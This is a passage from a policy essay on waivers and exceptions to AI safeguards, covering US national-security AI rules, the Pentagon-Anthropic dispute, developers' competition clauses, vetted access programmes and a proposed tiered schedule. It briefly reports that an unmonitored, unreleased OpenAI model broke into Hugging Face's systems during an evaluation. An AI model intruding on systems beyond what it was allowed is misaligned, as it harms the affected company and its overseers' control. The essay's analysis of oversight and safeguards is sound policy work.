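The trigger also covered cases in which a safeguard was itself harmful. The framework required agencies to check for significant differences in performance between demographic groups. To do this, an intelligence agency might have to collect data on people's ethnicity or religion that it would not otherwise hold, so waiving the check could protect privacy.

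Each year the defence secretary, the director of national intelligence and other department heads had to publish how many waivers their organisations had granted and how many were still active. Congress and the press could not have judged from these totals whether the reasons for the waivers were good, but they would have had figures to ask about, which is more than security agencies usually give outsiders.

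The choice of who could grant waivers was less satisfactory, because the framework also told these chief AI officers to remove barriers to the use of AI and advocate its benefits. Waivers also didn't become harder to renew over time. An officer could renew one every year on similar grounds, as presidents do with national emergencies. Everyone who received the immediate reports worked for the executive branch.

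### Uses that no waiver could permit

Waivers applied only to the safety practices and could not permit prohibited uses. Agencies could not, for example, use AI to track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights, or to infer a person's religion or political identity from biometric data alone. AI could not make the final decision on someone's immigration status. A human had to stay involved in actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

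Some of the other bans were narrower than they looked. Agencies could not use AI to suppress free speech "unlawfully", which the law already forbade. They also could not use it to estimate civilian casualties before a strike, unless they had tested it rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates. This second ban was in effect a safety practice that officials could not waive, which makes sense for a safeguard that matters most under pressure.

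Department heads could add categories to the list but had to publish them, except for any they kept in classified annexes. Changing the framework required a meeting of senior officials from across the government. But the framework was only presidential policy, so a later president could remove its minimum safeguards with a signature. Agencies had 180 days to adopt its practices, until about April 2025, so the waiver system had little more than a year to operate.

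### The order that replaced it

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. It rescinded the Biden memorandum that had called for the framework, together with "associated guidance". The White House justified the change by arguing that earlier administrations had slowed AI adoption with undue bureaucracy while competitors developed military AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties.

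NSPM-11 set a 90-day deadline, 3 September, for a new policy on AI in national security systems, a revised weapons directive and a classified annex. Neither the policy nor the directive appears to have been published by early December. The annex could exist without any public sign.

The old rules ended immediately, before the new policy was ready. Agencies were still bound by the law and their own policies, but the common procedure for waiving a safeguard lapsed, as did the yearly count of waivers. The White House could have kept the old framework in force until the new policy replaced it.

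The new policy may restore much of what lapsed. NSPM-11 calls for it to be as consistent as is appropriate with the rules for civilian agencies, which require written findings and public summaries of waivers. Following those rules closely would also extend the deadline for reporting a waiver from three days to 30.

### Waivers for keeping a supplier

NSPM-11's own waiver concerns contracts. The memorandum requires that no company be able, without the government's knowledge and approval, to block, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that American forces depend on. Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against this or the memorandum's other policies, even if they are only subcontractors.

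An agency may make an exception for up to a year if it needs the company for national security, for example to share intelligence about threats or to test a system. The agency should reduce the risks as appropriate and supervise the arrangement more closely. The head of the agency must personally report each exception to the president's advisers on national security and on science and technology.

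Agencies needed a waiver under the 2024 framework to use AI without one of the government's safety practices, whereas under NSPM-11 they may need one to keep buying from a company that insists on its own safeguards. The introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the NSPM-11 clause as aimed at companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology.

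NSPM-11 also requires AI to be reliable, robust and controllable, and forbids the security agencies from using it to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance. A company might therefore lose its contracts for supplying unreliable systems, and a waiver would then keep a known hazard in use. The one-year limit and the agency head's personal report are useful in either case. But the memorandum doesn't require a public count of exceptions or say whether an agency may renew one after the year ends.

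The American privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accused the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, saw more continuity than change, because both administrations made human commanders responsible for how the military uses AI. Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, argued that the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards, citing its plans for standard testing methods and a dedicated test range.

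Horowitz is probably right about the principles, but the waiver rules changed much more. The framework specified who could waive which safeguard, for how long and on what written grounds. NSPM-11 leaves nearly all of this to later documents, and it has no equivalent of the ban on removing humans from nuclear decisions. Horowitz himself doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out a policy built on accountability, and such doubts are harder to answer when the detailed rules are missing or secret.

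### Civilian agencies: publishing every waiver

M-25-21 requires civilian agencies to follow certain practices when they use high-impact AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The practices include testing a system and assessing its likely effects before using it. Vought, the budget director, gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following the practices. Agencies must safely stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply, unless they have waived the practice it fails to follow.

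The memorandum's waiver closely resembles the one in the 2024 framework. The chief AI officer must make a written finding specific to one application and cannot pass the decision to a subordinate. Damage to national security is not a ground for a waiver, since the memorandum excludes national security systems and doesn't require intelligence agencies to follow the practices.

Its main improvement is that agencies must publish, as far as the law permits, a summary of every waiver and its justification. An agency with no active waivers must say so, which lets outsiders distinguish it from one that failed to report. Legislators and journalists can also use the published justifications to check whether several agencies are waiving the same test, which would suggest that the test needs changing.

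M-25-21 sets weaker time limits than the framework, under which a waiver ended after a year unless the officer renewed it. The officer must now certify each year that the waiver is still valid, but the waiver doesn't automatically lapse without that certification. Automatic expiry would be safer because the safeguard would return if the officer did nothing.

Agencies also have two ways to avoid needing a waiver:

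- Reclassification: the memorandum presumes that certain uses are high-impact, but an official can conclude in writing that a particular one is not. The agency must publish a summary of this decision too.
- Pilots: a trial of "limited scale and duration" is exempt if the chief AI officer certifies it. Where possible, people affected by the trial must be able to opt out, and the agency should still follow the safety practices where practicable.

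Pilots are easier to overlook than waivers. The chief AI officer has to keep a central record of them, but the duty to publish summaries covers only waivers and reclassifications. The memorandum also sets no threshold, in people or months, at which a pilot becomes ordinary use. An agency could test a system for screening benefit claims in a few offices, extend the trial twice, and come to depend on the system while it is still classed as a pilot.

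A low number of waivers is therefore hard to interpret without the numbers of reclassifications and pilots. Suppose an agency has 40 uses in the presumed high-impact categories. It follows every practice for 25, reclassifies ten, runs four as pilots and waives a test for one. It would report one waiver, although 15 uses might lack at least one of the practices. Some or all of the reclassifications could be correct, but a reader would have to examine the reasons for each.

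### Autonomous weapons and urgent military need

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. American policy doesn't ban such weapons. Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires realistic testing against an enemy who adapts.

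Most new autonomous weapons must also pass senior review twice. Before formal development begins, the Pentagon's policy head, its research head and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, must approve the weapon. Before it is fielded, the policy head and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the head of acquisition. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or intended operating environment requires a new review.

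The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the deputy secretary of defence may waive this senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The review is additional to the ordinary weapons process, so a waiver mainly removes a second opinion from high-ranking officials and doesn't permit an untested weapon. This is still risky because the second opinion matters most for unfamiliar weapons, which are also the ones a commander may want quickly. "Urgent military need" is a weak limit in wartime, when almost any useful weapon meets it, and the deciding official is second in command of the department that wants the weapon.

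Nobody outside the Pentagon can say how often it has waived the senior review. In 2019, seven years after the directive took effect, a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Breaking Defense (2023) gave two possible explanations: either no proposed weapon had the features that trigger the review, or the Pentagon had waived it for any that did.

The directive's exemptions make the innocent explanation plausible. Weapons that attack only targets a human has chosen don't need the senior review. Neither do supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship by attacking objects such as incoming missiles. But the public statement would have been the same if the Pentagon had waived every review. Only a record of the waivers can show whether a safeguard that has never operated was unnecessary or failed.

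The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* now requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees of any waiver within 30 days, giving the rationale, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver should last. The notice must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex. The secretary must also report to the committees every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons the United States approves and deploys.

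The committees receive the notice after the waiver has taken effect, and the law doesn't limit how long the waiver lasts or require the skipped review to happen later. But the notice requirement also covers "any successor directive", so the Pentagon can't avoid it by reissuing the same rules under another name.

A revised directive could still leave the reporting duty without effect by removing the senior review, because there would then be no waivers to report. The committees would at least learn of the change, since a separate law requires the Pentagon to explain any change to the directive within 30 days.

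A Senate committee tried to close this gap in June 2026. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the committee's draft of the next defence act would write the review process into law, create a record of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch. The Pentagon's testing office would check the weapons, though the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon, and Liang considered the Senate text's prospects uncertain.

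### The Pentagon's case for speed

Defence secretary Pete Hegseth created a more general power in his AI strategy of 9 January 2026, which set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements the Pentagon has imposed on itself, but not those in statutes. He argued that military AI is a race, and that moving too slowly is more dangerous than using systems whose behaviour doesn't perfectly match what their users intend.

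The argument has some merit. In February 2020 the FDA insisted on a single faulty coronavirus test, which showed that strict rules can also lead to deaths. A large department also accumulates requirements that nobody would write today. If an enemy fields a better system first, soldiers may die because of a delay that produced no useful safety information.

But a race is a poor basis for an exception because it applies equally to every requirement. It can't help an official decide whether to waive a redundant form or a test of whether a weapon recognises civilians. The earlier model of urgency claims depends on the benefit and harm of relaxing a particular safeguard, whereas the Pentagon is asserting a large benefit from speed in general.

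A board whose purpose is to remove barriers also has little reason to decide that a barrier should stay. The standards that ACUS recommended for agency waivers would help, especially publishing the reasons for each waiver and stating how long it will last.

The board can waive only non-statutory requirements, so the source of each safeguard matters. It can't set aside the duty to notify Congress of weapons waivers, because that duty is in a statute. The senior review exists only in a directive.

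### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Hegseth also instructed the department in January to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. This brought the Pentagon into conflict with Anthropic, whose contract prohibited using its Claude models for mass surveillance within the United States or in fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic offered to adapt other parts of its usage policies but would not give up these two limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. In February and March 2026 the Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and turning to other suppliers, which Liang calls unprecedented coercive measures against an American technology company. By June the two sides were in a legal battle, and NSPM-11 had made the Pentagon's position on suppliers policy for all national security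 agencies.

The Pentagon's main argument is that commanders are accountable to civilian leaders, who are accountable to voters, whereas nobody elected a company's managers. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official said that the people who operate an AI tool and their commanders, not the software, are responsible for using it lawfully. The government also fears depending on suppliers, because it can't build the leading models on its own and a supplier that could restrict one during a war would have power over military operations. If the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's limits, it would also find it harder to refuse limits that another company might set for worse reasons.

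Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence but argued that "today, frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough" to power them. A developer may know more than its customer about how its model fails, and holding people accountable after a mistaken attack doesn't undo the deaths it caused. A contractual limit that both sides can read also differs from a hidden means of switching a system off during an operation.

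Nguyen separates the question of who controls a system once the military depends on it from the question of what the military may do with it. The government has a strong case on control, because forces that plan around a tool need to know that it will work, but that doesn't mean a supplier must agree in advance to every lawful use. A company can promise never to interfere with a deployed system and still decline to sell it for a particular purpose.

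The word "lawful" also restricts the government less than it appears to. For autonomous weapons, the main American restrictions beyond the general law of war are in the Pentagon's own directive, which it can rewrite. For surveillance, much depends on who interprets the law. Nguyen asks whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress should do so, and notes that NSPM-11 bans unlawful domestic surveillance without settling the question.

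The Pentagon demanded standing permission to use AI for all lawful purposes, with no trigger, end date or separate review of each use. This is closer to an exemption than to a derogation. The need for speed may be real, but the demand did not require the Pentagon to show that need or point to a specific emergency. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Pentagon is not publicly known to be using any frontier AI model in an autonomous weapon.

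A graded arrangement was at least conceivable for weapons. Amodei objected that present systems were not reliable enough, so the contract could have lifted the limit for a named weapon once that weapon had passed realistic tests and the senior review. This would have given the Pentagon a way to get the use it wanted, and Anthropic evidence about reliability. The two sides would still have had to agree on who judged the tests, and the Pentagon might have objected to giving a supplier any say in approving weapons.

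The same solution doesn't work for mass surveillance, because better performance makes the surveillance more powerful and so more threatening to the people under it. The objection is to the purpose of the surveillance, and only a legal or contractual limit can address that objection.

A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, and the Pentagon did. But it also labelled the supplier a security risk, which gives other developers a reason to drop their own limits before anyone asks. Defenders of the designation could answer that a supplier able to restrict a vital system is a risk, whatever its motives. Horowitz questions how the country benefits from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

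A court can decide whether the government used its powers lawfully against Anthropic, but not which uses of AI the country should allow. Nguyen argues that Congress should set those limits, which would address both the Pentagon's complaint about unelected companies and the worry that the executive interprets its own restrictions. The Senate committee's draft partly does this for weapons. Liang found the draft less specific on domestic surveillance than other proposals from Democratic senators.

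## AI developers' exceptions to their own safeguards

AI developers write many of the safeguards on their models themselves, as Anthropic did with the limits it refused to give up in its dispute with the Pentagon. They can also write the exceptions. Some have competition clauses, which let a developer relax its safeguards if a rival is less careful. Several also offer vetted access, which gives users the developer has checked a less restricted model.

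### OpenAI's competition clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It sets two capability thresholds for each. A model with "High" capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, such as thousands of deaths, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could create a new kind of threat, so it needs safeguards even during development.

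If another company develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area, on four conditions:

1. It has rigorously confirmed what the rival did.
2. It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

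OpenAI reasons that a careless rival raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. If criminals can already get help with an attack from another company's model, refusing the same request may protect few people.

The clause has a trigger, a duty to report and a minimum level of safeguards, but it has no end date and does not commit OpenAI to restoring its safeguards if the rival later improves. The minimum depends on the rival's safeguards, so the weaker those are, the further OpenAI may lower its own.

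OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to change the company's safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, but the company's leaders appoint its members and can decide without it. The board can reverse the decision. Outsiders test models or safeguards only if OpenAI thinks testing is warranted and suitable testers are available, and no outsider has to approve a change.

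OpenAI appears never to have announced a change under this clause. But competitors can also affect its ordinary decisions, because the advisory group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. A careless rival could therefore lower the standard without OpenAI having to meet the four conditions or tell the public.

### Anthropic's conditional commitments

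In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, the company rewrote the policy and dropped this unconditional promise.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not yet happened.

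Anthropic still commits to maintaining or improving its present protections against people with basic scientific training using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. For "highly capable" models, broadly those that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, its commitments depend on its competitors:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
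- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models are containing the risk, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay if necessary.
- If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

These cases leave out the most likely one, a close race in which some companies are careful and others are not. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it does not commit to it.

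Uncertainty about rivals therefore has different effects under the two policies. If OpenAI can't find out how well a rival protects its models, it can't use its competition clause and its safeguards stay in place, whereas if Anthropic can't find out, its duty to delay doesn't apply. Anthropic expects to often lack the information to tell which case it is in.

Anthropic has stricter rules on who decides. If it justifies going ahead largely by comparing its risks with those of other developers, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. The Trust's members have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. Anthropic must also publish its comparison with competitors and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

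An outside review of the risk report is required only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits important information. The reviewers can criticise the decision but not block it.

The policy also allows smaller departures. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and may deviate from the protections the report describes if it tracks noteworthy changes and reports them, generally in a later report. The public might therefore learn of a temporary relaxation only months after it ended.

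In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi objected that the February rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic can reply that stating its limits candidly was better than leaving in place a promise it expected to break. That is a reasonable defence of the new wording, but it doesn't help people who relied on the old wording.

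### Google DeepMind and the EU Code of Practice

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its February 2025 version, recommended some protections for the whole industry and stated that Google's own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This condition was much shorter than OpenAI's clause and, unlike that clause, did not require Google to confirm what a rival had done or to stay safer than the rival. Internal Google councils decide how to respond when a model reaches a danger threshold.

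The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, normally requires them to have independent evaluators test their most advanced models. They may skip this for a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model already on the market whose risks are acceptable. The new model must not score more than negligibly higher on relevant capability tests, and the developer must not foresee any materially different danger.

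A developer needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, so it will usually choose one of its own. This makes the Code's exception safer than a competition clause, because the developer compares its new model with one whose risks are acceptable rather than with a careless rival's. The exception also relaxes only the outside test, and the developer must still keep risks acceptable. However, the developer makes the comparison itself and may miss a danger that an independent evaluator would have found.

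| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind (2025 version) | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the comparison affects | Safeguards against severe harm | Whether to delay highly capable models | Adoption of some protections | Independent testing |
| Decider | Chief executive; the board can reverse | Board and Trust, if the comparison is decisive | Internal councils | The developer |
| Outside check | Optional testing | Review in limited cases | None specified for this condition | The EU's AI Office receives the developer's report |
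| Known use | None announced | In July 2026, Anthropic said the situation it feared had not arisen | None announced | Recorded in reports that are mostly confidential |

### When one exception triggers another

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause soon after the company published it, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI. The main problem is that a company that relaxes its safeguards becomes a less careful rival itself, which can trigger other companies' exceptions.

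Suppose three developers block 99, 98 and 60 per cent of dangerous requests. The first cites the third to justify dropping to 70 per cent. The second knows little about the third but can see what the first has done, so it drops to 75 per cent. Both still block more than the third, but by a much smaller margin. OpenAI's fourth condition would stop the decline at about 60 per cent if every company followed it. A company without such a condition could go lower and give the others a new reason to relax their safeguards.

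OpenAI's second condition doesn't prevent this either, because each company assesses only its own change. If a careless company's model creates a 5 per cent yearly chance of a major attack, another company might add 0.2 percentage points by relaxing its safeguards and call that insignificant. If ten companies did the same, the chance would rise to about 7 per cent.

The expense of safeguards adds to the temptation to relax them. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power they need. A company that dropped such a safeguard could spend the savings on catching up with its rivals.

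AI companies face a collective problem, because a developer that stopped alone might achieve little. But the company that judges whether a rival's conduct justifies an exception also profits from using it. An independent body that compared safeguards across companies could confirm whether the rival's conduct met the conditions for an exception, and whether several small relaxations were adding up to a large one.

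Existing law may limit the clauses. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and EU requirements, commits it not to deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risks unless it adds enough protection. OpenAI makes the first judgement of what is acceptable, but the commitment has no exception for careless rivals. It also covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

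### Astra, the first Critical model

OpenAI's rules were tested in August 2026, when the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was developing. During a recent evaluation, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

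The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified which safeguards would be adequate. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced stricter security requirements and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. It also promised to involve government agencies and selected safety organisations in testing.

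Eleven days later OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical but judged the new safeguards sufficient, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It had paused some training for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls before restarting a large training run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September.

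OpenAI argued that Astra met the ordinary standard instead of relying on the competition clause. It delayed the model and strengthened its protections to meet that standard. On OpenAI's own tests, Astra was also far better than its predecessor at respecting security restrictions. The delay is some evidence that a voluntary policy can slow a company down.

The framework had not defined the standard for Critical safeguards, and OpenAI set it during the weeks it was preparing the release. The smaller-scale work respected the duty to halt only if the August security rules already counted as that standard, and OpenAI also decided whether they did. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it appears to have published no new version by early December.

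A developer that can rewrite a rule doesn't need an exception to it. Anthropic (2026) describes a minor example from 2024 on its page of policy updates. The company completed a round of safety evaluations three days late, and its new policy extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. It explained that the shorter interval led to rushed work, which may well be true, but an outsider would find it hard to tell whether the company was improving the rule or making it easier to meet. Anthropic must now consult the Trust and get board approval before changing the policy, and it publishes a list of the changes.

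### Vetted access

Vetted access is an exemption based on the user's identity and purpose. In its release of 9 November 2026, Anthropic kept its split between a public model, Claude Fable 5.2, and a restricted-access one, Claude Mythos 5.2. Both are the same underlying model, but organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions in those fields.

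Anthropic had planned something similar since 2024, when it described a review of how trustworthy the applicant is and how beneficial the intended use would be. The review was meant to compensate for Anthropic's adjustments to its safeguards.

OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity is called Daybreak. Together with the restrictions on ordinary accounts, it creates several levels:

| Level | Who gets it | What changes |
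|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk accounts | Users whom OpenAI considers more likely to cause harm | The model refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests |
| General access | Everyone else | Standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved users, for defensive work | Fewer refusals on eligible models |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations with separate approval, for advanced authorised work | Access to specialised cybersecurity models |

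OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* advises most companies to start with Blue. OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers first, then extend access through Blue. This let it look for misuse among a few known users before more people had access.

Individual applicants must be at least 18. In deciding what to allow, OpenAI considers their identity, the risks, the intended use and whether they can help strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Some safeguards still apply after approval. Users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell their access or pass it on to customers, according to OpenAI's overview of the programme.

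SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI was adding monitoring to detect unauthorised activity and would require approved users to log in with physical security keys. A key makes a stolen password less useful, and monitoring can catch an approved user who later misuses the model. Neither would help if someone stole the model itself. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so the restrictions on either might not bind a thief.

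Developers can also withdraw access by mistake. When OpenAI did this to some Daybreak users, it apologised and asked them to reapply under its current requirements, with no guarantee of approval. A hospital could suffer real damage if its security team lost access during an attack. Users who lose access through no fault of their own should get it back while the company rechecks them, unless there is evidence of misuse.

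Criminals have obtained user data from Apple and Meta by forging emergency requests. Vetting has an advantage over relying on such requests, because the developer can check who someone is before a crisis, when it has time, and then needs to check only the claimed emergency. An electricity company could apply for a higher level of access in advance and use it only during an attack. The existing programmes instead give approved users standing access, which is simpler but exposes the less restricted model for longer.

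The developer still decides who qualifies, and it earns money from the customers it approves. If it approved nearly everyone, the restricted version would become an ordinary product, much as the override in the Norwegian hospitals became an ordinary way to open records. Publishing the numbers of applications, refusals and withdrawals, along with confirmed cases of misuse, would help outsiders judge whether the vetting works.

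### Exceptions for governments

Anthropic also makes exceptions to its usage policy for selected government agencies. In June 2024 it announced contracts that allowed legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns or warning of military action. Its bans on using Claude for disinformation, weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations still applied.

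This exception was narrow and kept a minimum set of restrictions. Anthropic decided whether a particular agency's legal powers and safeguards were adequate. It published the general terms, but outsiders can't easily check how an intelligence agency uses a model in secret. The Pentagon later demanded "any lawful use," which would have removed those minimum restrictions.

### The June 2026 order

Governments can also invoke urgency to tighten safeguards. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department cited national security to stop foreign access to two Anthropic models, and both went offline worldwide. The order followed an allegation that the models' safeguards had failed. Access returned in stages, first for approved institutions, and the controls ended on 30 June.

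A restriction is usually easier to reverse than a relaxation. The department could restore access to the models within weeks, but nobody can take back dangerous instructions once a model has given them out. This is a good reason to accept weaker evidence for a short restriction.

Under the earlier model of urgency claims, the case for restricting an AI model weakens as the resulting outage continues. Suppose the restriction brings a benefit of 9 if the danger is real and a loss of 1 if it isn't. The restriction is worthwhile if the chance of real danger exceeds 1 / (9 + 1), or 0.1. If the outage continues until the loss reaches 9 while the benefit stays the same, the threshold rises to 9 / (9 + 9), or 0.5. A government might therefore act on a serious but unconfirmed report, but it should need better evidence to keep the restriction in place.

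The harm also depends on how many people lose access. The order concerned foreign access, but it cut off users everywhere, including people in the United States who relied on the models to defend networks. Before issuing such an order, officials should find out whether the developer can comply without shutting down the whole service. If it can't, they should weigh the harm of a complete shutdown.

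The staged return was a graded exception in practice. Approved institutions could use the models again while most people remained restricted, which reduced the disruption from the outage and exposed the models to fewer unknown users. The method resembles vetted access, except that it began with a ban. Each stage should have its own test, such as evidence that the developer has corrected the fault before the public regains access. Otherwise the government could favour the institutions it likes, or restore everyone's access merely because the outage had become inconvenient.

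A false or exaggerated claim can do harm in this direction too. A government could cite national security to punish a company or help its competitors, and a rival could report a fault with the same aims. The US government was in a legal battle with Anthropic at the time. This is a strong reason to have someone outside the executive examine the evidence, in private if necessary, although it doesn't prove that the government's concern was insincere.

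That review is still needed even though the controls have ended. If the alleged failure was real, other developers' models may have the same fault, and those developers should test for it. If it was not, the department should have to provide more evidence before it takes a model offline again.

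## Could tiers for relaxing AI safeguards be bounded?

Existing laws and company policies contain most of the parts a bounded AI exception would need, though no single one has them all. The schedule below combines them in four tiers. It is an illustration that no government or company has adopted, and its time limits are rough choices.

### An illustrative schedule

| Part | Tier 1: vetted access for named users | Tier 2: proof of safety postponed | Tier 3: a named requirement waived | Tier 4: the floor |
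|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A confirmed incident and a task the public model refuses | An officially declared emergency that will do serious harm before testing can finish | In such an emergency, one requirement itself causes serious harm that tiers 1 and 2 can't prevent | None |
| Standard of proof | Verified identity and a second source for the incident | The regulator's own tests suggest that the system probably meets the requirements | Clear and convincing evidence about one system in one setting | No evidence suffices |
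| Decider | The developer, under the regulator's criteria | The regulator | An independent panel with security clearance | Nobody |
| Longest duration | 30 days | 90 days | 30 days | Not applicable |
| Renewal | By the regulator, on fresh evidence | Once, by the panel, on new test results | By the legislature, with a larger majority each time | Not applicable |
| Reporting | To the regulator within 24 hours; public totals every quarter | To other regulators at once; public reasons within 15 days | To the legislature within three days; public summary | Requests to relax it go to the legislature |
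| After-the-fact review | The regulator samples the logs | The panel compares the late proof with the regulator's first judgement | An opposition-led committee reports within a year | Courts and ordinary penalties |

Tier 1 changes who may use a less restricted model and leaves the public version alone, as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Daybreak do. Those programmes give approved users standing access, but under Tier 1 a security team would apply in advance and use the model only during an incident. A second source is required because fake police requests fooled Apple and Meta. The 24-hour deadline comes from California's law SB 53. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law sets this deadline for AI incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Article 5 of the EU AI Act likewise requires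 a time limit on each authorisation, and the 2024 American framework required public totals. The regulator handles renewals because English officials who could extend their own data notices by letter did so four times. It samples the logs because the Norwegian hospitals' logs were too long for anyone to check in full.

Tier 2 follows Article 46 of the AI Act and the FDA's emergency use authorisations, which let a product into use before the proof is complete. The requirement for an officially declared emergency comes from the EU Data Act. The 15-day period comes from Article 46, which gives other member states that long to object. The regulator has to run its own tests because the FDA relied on the sellers when it opened the market to antibody tests, and that approach failed. The limit is 90 days because independent evidence exposed the FDA's two mistakes within about three months. Allowing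 only one renewal, by a different body, should keep systems from staying in use without review, as 370 laboratory tests did. This tier would cover only systems that the developer runs on its own computers and can switch off.

Tier 3 takes its trigger, a safeguard that itself endangers people, from the 2024 American waiver clause, but leaves out that clause's broader grounds, such as obstructing critical operations. The rule that milder measures come first is from the Siracusa Principles, and the independent decision-maker is from Article 5. The three-day report comes from the 2024 framework, and the public summary from the rules for American civilian agencies. The renewals and the final report follow Ackerman. The first renewal needs a simple majority, the second needs 60 per cent, and so on. The thirty-day period falls between his opening stage of a week or two and his two-month renewals.

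In the model of urgency claims, evidence that justifies a small relaxation may not justify a large one, so the standard of proof rises with each tier. At every tier, claimants who lied or were reckless would face a penalty, as people who misused Australia's COVIDSafe data did, but those who made an honest mistake would not.

The floor would contain at least:

- safeguards against helping anyone make weapons that could kill large numbers of people;
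- protection of a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone who has them run the model, against theft and against publication before testing is complete;
- monitoring, and a person's ability to stop the system;
- the reporting and review duties in the schedule itself.

The floor includes reporting and review duties because human rights law also protects some of the procedures that guard a right. The 2024 framework had a floor too, but a later president removed it unilaterally, so this one should be set in statute.

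### Hospitals under attack

Suppose attackers use AI to lock the patient records of 14 hospitals on a Friday night, and ambulances have to go elsewhere. The hospitals' security team asks a public AI model for code to show which other machines the attackers could enter. The model refuses because attackers could use the same code. The team then asks the developer for a less restricted version.

1. Identity: the team registered in the spring, so the developer has its members' names and a telephone number. It calls the number.
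2. Trigger: the national cybersecurity agency confirms the attack. The developer now has a source besides the team's word.
3. Scope: twelve named people may use the model on the hospitals' own networks. Its filters on biological weapons stay on, and so does the monitoring.
4. Reporting: by Saturday night the regulator has the names, the reasons and the scope.
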